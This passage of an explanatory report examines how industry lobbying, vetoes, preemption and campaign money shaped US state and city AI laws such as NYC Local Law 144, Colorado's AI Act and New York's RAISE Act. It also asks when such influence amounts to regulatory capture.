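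No single organization promoted these bans the way Fathom promoted verification. Journalists, tenant groups and a federal antitrust lawsuit all drew attention to the software. Renters also have a larger stake than most people affected by AI. If a program adds $50 to the monthly rent, a tenant loses $600 a year, which is enough to justify going to a council meeting.

### Who sits on the state AI committees

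Many states have appointed a committee to study AI before they regulate it. Migineishvili and colleagues searched every state and found such committees in 31, of which 18 had published a report. Some of those reports name the people the committee heard from.

Across the 18 reports, labor and community groups appeared less often than companies and officials. New Jersey's report listed 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, including Microsoft and startups, and 11 from universities. Three represented civic groups, and one of them worked for a governmental organization. The same report recommended that the state prioritize underserved communities. Kentucky's committee heard from government officials, Microsoft and Google.

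The researchers also scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving 0 if a report left the subject out, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a real discussion. With 18 reports, benefits and risks could each score up to 36 in an area. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

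The study doesn't compare committees that heard mostly from industry with committees that didn't, so it doesn't show whether the guest lists led to the committees' interest in benefits. Eleven of the 18 states had set up their committees partly to promote economic growth, so that interest may have come before the invitations. One of the researchers works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which takes part in these debates.

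Membership in a working group matters because the group meets before there is a bill to oppose. In March 2025, a coalition objected that a proposed Maryland working group consisted almost entirely of business representatives, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025). Connecticut's newest working group first met around the start of September 2026, with Maroney as one of its two chairs.

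### What predicts whether AI bills pass

Three studies have looked for conditions that make AI laws more likely. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined which states adopted an AI law and when. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, looked for combinations of conditions shared by states with similar results. Kim estimated each bill's chance of passing.

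| Study | Bills | Linked to more success | Linked to less success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 181 from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 passed | Larger state economy and full Democratic control, both weakly | Higher unemployment and inflation |
| Denford and colleagues | 386 in 2025 | Strong local business environment | Few highly educated or high-tech workers; high incomes combined with Democratic-leaning voters |
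| Kim | More than 600 from 2017 to 2025 | Sponsor aligned with both legislature and governor; more co-sponsors; more technology jobs; more institutional capacity | Higher education levels, larger economy and more Republican presidential votes |

Some of the findings contradict each other because the studies measure different things. Suppose a large state considers 100 AI bills and passes five, while a small state considers five and passes one. The large state is more active, but a bill in the small state is four times as likely to pass. That may be why a larger economy helps in the first study and hurts in Kim's.

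In Parinandi and colleagues' main model, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds that a state would adopt its first AI law. They suggest that legislators didn't want to look inattentive to jobs. The pandemic may also explain the result, since it raised unemployment and disrupted legislative sessions in 2020. The inflation result is even weaker evidence about the states, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year.

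The same study examined over 1,700 votes by individual legislators. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI, while votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear party pattern.

Denford and colleagues found that bills failed less often in states with strong business environments, and they describe businesses as co-producers of policy who improve the drafting. Fewer bills could also fail because companies stop those they dislike before a vote, or let through only those that ask little of them. The passage rates partly fit the last explanation. Of 114 bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government itself operates, 38.6% passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust.

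Their sample also calls for some caution because it holds about a third as many bills as MultiState counted for 2025. An earlier article in the series found that no bill against AI-made sexual images had yet become law, although MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws that year.

Kim's strongest results are about ordinary politics. A bill is more likely to pass if its sponsor's party controls the legislature and the governorship, or if it has many co-sponsors. It therefore makes sense for advocates to choose a well-placed sponsor, though Fiefia belonged to Utah's majority party and his bill still failed because of a memo from his own party's president.

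None of the three studies reports a measure of lobbying, model bills or membership in a network like Maroney's. The closest is Parinandi and colleagues' test of whether a state was more likely to adopt an AI law after a neighbor had. They found no significant effect, but with so few laws the estimate is compatible with anything from a neighbor's law cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by almost 15. Their data also end in 2022, a year before Maroney's group first met, and a test based on shared borders would not have linked Connecticut to Colorado.

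## How do companies and trade groups change a rule once it is proposed?

Passing a bill rarely settles what it will require. An agency may still have to define its terms, a governor can veto or bargain over it, the legislature can replace it later, and a higher level of government can override it. Companies and their trade associations have pressed for changes to AI rules at each of these points. Comparing versions of a rule shows what changed, but showing who caused the change is often harder.

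### New York City defines a hiring tool

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. An employer that uses an automated decision tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

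The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published drafts of its rule in September and December 2022, took comments on both, and adopted the final rule in April 2023. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

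An employer might rank applicants by combining a software score, a résumé review and a skills test, using weights the applicants can't see. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the résumé and 33% for the test, the law probably doesn't apply, although the score still counts for about a third of the ranking.

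*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 comments on the December draft and interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. Civil society groups often asked the agency to remove the phrase "substantially assist", because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. The agency could hardly have deleted the phrase, because it was in the law the council passed. But the agency could choose how narrowly to define it, and in response to the first round of comments it modified the definition of a hiring tool "to ensure greater focus".

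Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had filed comments themselves, so they were not neutral. But Quartz reported that Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also thought the law had been "watered down".

Businesses didn't get everything they asked for. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. It asked for a healthcare exemption and objected to giving candidates ten business days' notice, according to its comment in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The agency kept the ten-day notice, and its list of changes mentions no healthcare exemption. The agency also widened its definition of AI after the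 last round of comments. One comment on the December draft refers to a third condition in the definition, apparently about how developers test their models, which is not in the final version.

Workday, the Society for Human Resource Management and the law firm Gibson Dunn all commented, as did the New York Civil Liberties Union. Labor unions barely took part, although the law concerns hiring and promotion.

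### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers in the months after enforcement of the law began in July 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't call the other employers violators, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. They called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

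Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could cite that ratio in a lawsuit, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

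A longer search found more audits, but still few. After hundreds of hours, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite. The law may not cover what many of those programs do, so the 98% figure doesn't show how many companies should have posted an audit.

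Weak enforcement also contributed. The state comptroller audited the city agency's work up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right office. A broader definition would not have fixed these problems. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

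Some critics opposed the law altogether. The head of Job Creators Network, a business group, told Fox Business that checking for disparities would produce findings of discrimination "where none occurred" (*NYC's new AI hiring software regulations hit with pushback from business groups*). A commenter on the draft rules argued that people who skim résumés for ten seconds are biased too, and leave no record of their reasons. That is a fair criticism, since the law requires no comparable audit of human reviewers. It is a weaker argument for exempting the software, because audits are one way to find out whether it does better than people.

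### Colorado replaces a law before it takes effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on AI, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and technology companies warned that its requirements would drive businesses away from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 2026. They had also considered an "AI Sunshine Act" that would have required that rejected applicants be told up to 20 factors the software had used and would have made developers jointly liable for discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025) reports that the technology industry also objected to that version.

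In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act on free speech and equal protection grounds. The Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on May 1. The bill passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, LawFuel reports, and Polis signed it on May 14.

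| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, such as hiring |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the system | Tell people that a tool is in use and explain decisions that go against them |
| Checking for risks | Detailed impact assessments and disclosures to the attorney general | No assessments, but developers must tell customers about known risks |
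| Vendor contracts | No comparable rule | Cancels clauses that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of a tool |

The rows draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Xikis's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, Holland & Knight (2026), McDermott, and MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). Colorado's new law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

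The replacement is close to what the industry had asked for. In September 2025 David Edmonson of TechNet, a technology trade association, said transparency was often "a more workable path" than heavier mandates. But the industry also had allies in the state government, including Polis, who had publicly supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

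The lawsuit probably weakened the act's supporters. Nobody could enforce the law while the court considered the case, so they had more reason than a year earlier to accept a narrower one that might take effect. That may help explain the lopsided votes.

Consumer advocates kept some of what they wanted. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law still applies broadly to AI used in important decisions. The law's phrase "materially influence" also seems to cover more than the "controlling factor" wording in Workday's draft. Brianna Titone, a Colorado representative who cosponsored the 2024 act, had warned that disclosure accomplishes little without liability, because a person who learns why software rejected them may still have "no recourse". The rule on vendor contracts partly addresses that concern by barring companies from using contracts to pass the cost of their own discrimination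 to others.

### Governor Hochul and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act targeted developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Meta, and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as the use of AI to make deadly weapons. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, lobbied against it in the legislature. After the bill passed in June 2025, they pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

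To stop a bill in the legislature, lobbyists need to persuade a majority in at least one chamber, or its leaders. Once the bill reaches the governor, they need to persuade only one person, and in this case they had six months to do it. Instead of simply signing or vetoing a bill, New York governors can agree to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass specified amendments in the next session.

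Hochul took that route in December 2025. The bill that reached her barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version she negotiated dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and followed California's SB 53 much more closely. Developers still have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

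The companies didn't get the veto they wanted, but New York's law no longer prohibits any releases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Hochul may have agreed, or may have wanted the law to match California's. The published record doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered.

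### Vetoes that shape the next bill

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a broad bill on high-risk AI in 2025. Its sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, suggested a narrower bill on transparency and disclosure. She told Bloomberg Government that she was not intimidated, "but we also have to be practical".

California is a clearer example because the old and new texts are both available. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the use of AI in managing workers, and in 2026 legislators tried again with SB 947. The vetoed bill would have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main reason for a decision about a worker. SB 947 would let employers use customer reviews as part of the evidence for disciplining or firing someone. It also drops a requirement to give workers advance notice, because a state privacy agency had already adopted rules on that. MultiState describes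 these changes as responses to Newsom's concerns.

A driver whose app deactivates her after bad reviews would have less protection under the second bill than under the first. Newsom didn't have to negotiate this change, because a sponsor whose bill was vetoed has good reason to write the next one to satisfy the governor.

### Preemption from Washington

A trade group that can't win in dozens of state capitals can ask Congress to override state laws. In 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans circulated similar language that November. An attempt to attach it to a defense bill also failed.

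President Trump's executive order against state AI laws followed in December. Six months later, there was no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under it, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Colorado is a partial exception, because the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit there but didn't file its own.

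In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that division, Local Law 144 would survive because it regulates employers, but the RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois would be preempted. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced them.

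Colorado's new law could be hard to classify as regulating either the use or the development of AI. Its notice duties concern use, but it also requires developers to tell customers about known risks. A company could argue that this requirement regulates development, and a court would have to decide.

The draft would give the public some protections in return. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the bill set a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the draft, and preemption had stalled by September.

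The midterm elections have changed who would write the next version. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and a federal standard remains possible, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026).

### Limits on cities

States have also preempted some city rules on AI. Texas's 2025 AI law overrides local rules on the use of AI systems, including in areas a city council might want to regulate, such as hiring or housing. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how advanced AI developers manage catastrophic risks. Few cities would have written such rules, so this clause probably has little effect on them.

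A city's limited jurisdiction can also narrow an ordinance before anyone lobbies. Most employers lease their hiring software, but New York could not easily regulate vendors based elsewhere, so Local Law 144 put all its duties on employers. Auditors then had to persuade vendors to hand over data.

### The money

Companies' total spending on lobbying over AI rules is hard to calculate because each state collects its own reports, and a company that lobbies on 20 bills may not have to say how much it spent on each. In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

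Election money is easier to trace. In August 2025 several investors and AI executives committed an initial $100 million to Leading the Future, a network that includes *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity. Meta launched two super PACs, one for California and one for state races nationally, and said it was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on each. The advocacy group Encode had a California PAC with about $120,000, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025).

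The initial commitment to Leading the Future was more than 800 times the size of Encode's fund, but Encode's side had other funding too. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Money on this scale can affect a bill without being spent, because a legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may drop the bill before anyone buys an advertisement, and there would be no record of it. By September 2026, though, state lawmakers increasingly thought that fighting the industry would help them win, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes reporting by Politico. Doug Fiefia, whose child safety and AI bill had failed in Utah after the White House opposed it, beat a state senator supported by Leading the Future and said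 he would revive the bill.

### The cost of 50 sets of rules

The industry most often argues that having different rules in each state raises the cost of doing business and hurts small companies most. CCIA makes this argument for a wide range of technology companies, while Engine and the American Innovators Network make it for startups.

Differing state laws can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a company sells hiring software in five states and pays lawyers $20,000 to adapt it to each state's law. The total of $100,000 is 10% of revenue for a startup that takes in $1 million a year and 0.01% for a company that takes in $1 billion. State rules do differ. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in employment decisions but doesn't specify what the notice must include, while Colorado's failed Sunshine Act would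 have required a list of factors. The startup could save on lawyers by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then one state would effectively set the rules for the startup's customers in the other states.

The argument is much weaker against the laws that the largest companies have fought hardest. California's and New York's safety laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which no small startup has. The June 2026 draft would have preempted those laws and left the hiring laws in place. It would have spared AI developers of every size some duties, such as publishing the training data summaries that California requires. But a startup selling hiring software would still have needed advice in all five states.

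States can also make their AI laws more alike without Congress. Colorado and Connecticut both chose in 2026 to require notice rather than audits, and New York moved its text closer to California's. Technology lobbyists now put more effort into making state laws consistent than into preventing them.

### AI companies on both sides

AI developers disagree about these laws. Anthropic favors safety requirements for the largest developers and supports some of the groups that lobby for them. Its critics in the industry say it wants rules that would put competitors at a disadvantage. Anthropic replies that its proposals cover only companies earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden startups. The proposals would cover Anthropic as well, though a company can accept a law more easily if it already does most of what the law requires.

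OpenAI promotes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt a common safety standard that could serve as a national one. Its president, Brockman, is also one of the main donors to Leading the Future. These efforts may be compatible, since a company can oppose strict laws and still prefer one moderate law to many different ones. xAI went to court against Colorado, and Meta set up its own super PACs instead of relying on the industry's.

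Some businesses profit from regulation. In the comments on New York's hiring rule, firms that sell audits argued for keeping audits independent, while one hiring platform suggested that companies use internal teams instead. Both positions matched the commenters' commercial interests, though that doesn't make either position wrong.

### Advocates who stay and voters who are angry

Civil society groups took part in New York's rulemaking, but companies can usually afford to follow a rule for longer. That may be changing, since PYMNTS reported that advocacy groups that support tougher AI rules had raised enough money by September 2026 to keep a steady presence in statehouses. A group with a permanent lobbyist can follow a bill to the governor's office and into the next session, when legislators make most of the changes described here.

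Public anger has helped supporters of AI regulation. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, said that legislators became more interested in regulating AI as polls turned against the technology. His account is credible because the shift hurts his group. Governors who had been receptive to the industry, including Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, and Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, also came under pressure, mainly over data centers.

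The industry has lost less than it might seem. States enacted fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and several of the year's new laws require less of companies than earlier bills would have. In Maryland, the industry helped stall Senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots. She expected a bill to protect children from chatbots to do better in 2027.

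## When does influence over AI rules count as capture?

Critics of an AI rule often say that an industry captured the people who wrote it. That is a more serious charge than saying a company lobbied and won, since lobbying is legal and lobbyists are sometimes right. *Regulatory capture* means that a regulated company or industry shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture is hard to prove, and none of the best-known state and local AI disputes has a complete enough record to prove it.

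### From Stigler to a stricter test

In 1971 the economist George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included occupational licensing, which can keep newcomers out of a trade, and state limits on truck weights. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it became the standard source for the idea.

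Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained and who lost by it. But nearly every rule benefits someone. Auditing firms gain when a city requires bias audits of hiring software, which doesn't show that they got the law passed.

Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone claiming capture should describe the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong, then show that policy shifted away from it and toward the special interest. They should also show that the special interest intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The shift has to be consistent or repeated, so one favorable decision is not enough.

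Carpenter and Moss illustrate the difference with a letter that scholars have quoted for decades. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal commission regulating railroads, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, but not what the commission did.

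They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a law on hiring software would be worth $10 million a year to a state's residents, and industry pressure cuts that to $4 million. This is weak capture, because residents are still better off than with no law. If the pressure instead produced a law that left residents $2 million a year worse off than with no law, that would be strong capture, and they would do better to repeal or replace the law.

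Stigler worried about companies using rules to keep out competitors. Most complaints about influence over AI rules concern what Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*, in which companies get a rule weakened or left unenforced. They think weakening is less likely to be capture when elected bodies do it, because voters can approve or punish those bodies at the next election. That reasoning is weaker when few voters have heard of the bill.

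The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that elected officials have passed. This works well for New York City's hiring rule, where an unelected agency narrowed a phrase in a law the council had passed. It doesn't work when the suspected influence shaped the statute itself, as it would have with Workday's model bill.

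Some writers use a much looser definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that warns of capture in AI, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, every successful lobbying campaign counts as capture, including one for a stricter law.

### Persuasion, threats and compromise

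Bell and Hindmoor (2024), in *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power*, distinguish power from influence, following the political theorist Keith Dowding. Suppose a city council would rather review every police device than exempt some. The police would be using power if they made a threat or an offer that changed the consequences of each choice for the council. If they instead used honest persuasion, giving the council information and reasons that made full review look less attractive than it had seemed, they would be using influence.

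Manipulation can look like persuasion, but Dowding separates them by sincerity. An honest persuader believes the reasons they give and wouldn't switch to another argument just because it worked. For example, a lobbyist for hiring software might tell legislators that a recruiter always makes the final decision. This is persuasion if the lobbyist believes it, even if it is wrong, but manipulation if the lobbyist knows that recruiters almost never overrule the software and leaves that out.

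Bell and Hindmoor interviewed government relations executives at large Australian companies and found that they usually sought negotiated agreements through persuasion. Lobbyists have reason to describe their work that way, and Bell and Hindmoor think American lobbying is somewhat more aggressive.

Carpenter and Moss count influence as capture only if an industry *knowingly* pushes regulation away from the public interest. If a company believes its bill is good for everyone, its influence would not count as capture, even if the bill did harm. They accept that this standard will miss some cases, because they think people diagnose capture far too often. The standard may be too strict, since a company rarely writes down that it expects its own proposal to hurt the public.

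Industry advice can also make a rule better. If a vendor's engineer shows an agency that a required test doesn't measure bias, and the agency fixes the test, the public and the vendor both benefit. Compromise is harder to judge because each side gives something up. It helps to know whether the people who stood to lose took part in the negotiations, and what would have happened if they had refused to agree.

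### The channels researchers have mapped

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, made an early attempt to list the ways companies influence AI policy. They identified 15 channels, then interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert the list and asked which channels mattered most.

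| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet and brief policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research, or promote particular researchers, that policymakers then rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what policymakers learn about their products | 9 |

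Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how much people can disagree about the public interest even before they consider a company's conduct.

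The interviews were mostly about national policy on general-purpose AI, at a time when no such rules were in force in the United States. They are a weaker guide to a police department buying cameras, where the vendor may be the only company involved.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) extends the list, sorting tactics into 27 types and finding 249 instances in 100 news articles. One of the most common categories, evading the law, includes violations of privacy and copyright law. A company can break a privacy law without influencing anyone who writes or enforces it, so many of these instances wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how far capture occurs.

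### Shared outlook and borrowed knowledge

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without being offered anything. The law professor James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, know socially or consider higher in status. A technology official who used to work for a vendor might see a data-sharing feature as an ordinary convenience because everyone at the old job did. Carpenter and Moss would still require evidence that companies deliberately cultivated this outlook and that the public was worse off for it.

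Dependence on a company's knowledge is easier to observe. At a 2023 hearing in Washington state, Workday lobbyist Jarrell Cook told legislators that "most lawmakers are not running for office thinking about AI" as often as his company did, The Record reported. He was probably right, which made the company's help useful but would also have made it hard for legislators to check.

One theory is that companies gain an advantage by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments about AI submitted to federal agencies. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Companies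 therefore don't seem to dominate what regulators know through public comments alone.

That finding does not rule out other routes of influence. The study did not cover private briefings or the reports that commenters attached to their letters. A vendor may also have nothing to cite when it describes how its own product works, although that description could be the most influential information an agency receives.

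### Four cases against the test

None of the four cases below meets every part of Carpenter and Moss's test. San Diego's police exemptions come closest.

| Case | Public interest | Shift toward the interest | Action that caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's definition | Stated on both sides, disputed | In bills | Well documented in three states |
| Colorado's rewritten law | Disputed | Clear | One of several causes |
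| San Diego's police exemptions | Set out in the city's own ordinance | Clear | Strong evidence for the 2022 exemption |
| Lexipol's AI policies | Partly stated | Not shown | Not shown |

The evidence that Workday tried to influence state AI rules is unusually good. It sent out a model bill, and in March 2024 one of its executives presented its ideas to James Maroney's multistate group of legislators. Whether its approach serves the public interest is disputed. Workday says the law should treat software that advises a person differently from software that decides. The CWA guide describes the resulting bills as the industry's way of saying "regulate us" while giving up little.

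The evidence of a lasting shift is much weaker. Connecticut's bill failed that year, and California's sponsor replaced the disputed phrase "controlling factor". Pluribus News reported that earlier changes to the California bill led Workday to move from endorsing it to supporting it only if amended, which a company in control of the bill would not have needed to do. The record points to a determined attempt to shape the law, with some success in the drafting.

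Colorado's 2024 AI Act set up a task force to review the law. After legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025, Governor Jared Polis replaced the task force with a working group, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) reports that he did so on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The working group's meetings were not fully public, and the bill that replaced the act was, with one exception, virtually identical to the group's draft. A sponsor of the 2024 act blamed "massive amounts of money" for its fate, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*.

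The same article gives the best evidence that the result was a fair compromise. Adam Fox, a consumer health advocate who served on the group, defended it as the product of long negotiation and tradeoffs. Reed Smith's *Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reports that other supporters told legislators the group had spent six months and hundreds of hours on it.

Whether the change went against the public interest depends on the standard used. The replacement clearly gives consumers less than the 2024 statute did. But the legislature passed both, the replacement by large margins, so comparing the statutes doesn't show which one served the public. The cause of the change is also hard to isolate. xAI's lawsuit had already stopped enforcement of the 2024 act, and the replacement removed many of the provisions the company was challenging, as EPIC notes. Business influence over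 the process is well supported, while capture is plausible but unproved.

The public interest is easiest to state in San Diego, because the city council had already approved an ordinance requiring review of police technology. In 2022 the police chief warned that he would pull officers off federal task forces. That was a threat in Dowding's terms, although the chief may have sincerely believed that review would expose secret operations. The council exempted the task forces, and in 2024 it also exempted police databases. The definition of capture requires a repeated shift, and two rounds of exemptions come close to that.

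Several facts count against calling it capture. An elected council made both decisions in public, and some of the 2024 changes, such as exempting ordinary office software, were sensible. The ordinance also still worked well enough for the council to use its annual review to end the license plate reader program in 2026. But Oakland's lighter reporting rule suggests that task forces didn't need a full exemption, so weak capture is a reasonable description of that change, though not of the whole ordinance.

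Police have an advantage over a regulated company because they work for the city. A council member hears the chief both as the head of the department under review and as the city's own expert on crime, whereas a software vendor has to earn that kind of trust.

Wei and colleagues' list includes influence over private bodies that act as regulators, such as auditors. Lexipol writes manuals that police officers must follow, and it could be an example if the departments that buy the manuals shaped the text. Lexipol was reluctant to write rules stricter than court decisions require, which is consistent with such influence, but it kept few records of its reasons.

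For AI policies, the available evidence points away from Lexipol, because its template included audits and Bozeman's version left them out. To show that Lexipol shifted the rules, a critic would also need to know what rules the department would have had without the company, and it may have had none.

### Can advocates capture a commission or a legislature?

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test with companies in mind, but they say other interests can also capture regulation, including labor unions and activists who value a goal such as safety more than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that schools, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry could try to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their income.

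The test fits unions and professions fairly well, because their gains are concrete. California's law barring community colleges from replacing faculty with AI protects particular jobs, much as Stigler thought occupational licensing did. But students may well prefer human teachers, and the law would count as capture only if someone could show that it left students or taxpayers worse off and that the union knew it would.

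A test that requires groups to know they aren't serving the public fits groups with a cause much less well. A privacy group's interest is its view of what is good for the public, so its members will almost always believe they are serving the public and could hardly ever be guilty of capture. A fairer test is whether they want much more of something than informed residents do. In San Diego, that would mean asking residents how they weigh an eight-month wait for police cameras against the protections they got in return, which no one appears to have done.

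Oakland's privacy commission is the obvious case to examine for capture by advocates, because its longtime chair, Brian Hofer, also ran a privacy organization that sued the city. But the council created the commission to protect privacy, so choosing privacy advocates fit that purpose. The commission's role is also only advisory, so capturing it would not be enough to change the city's rules.

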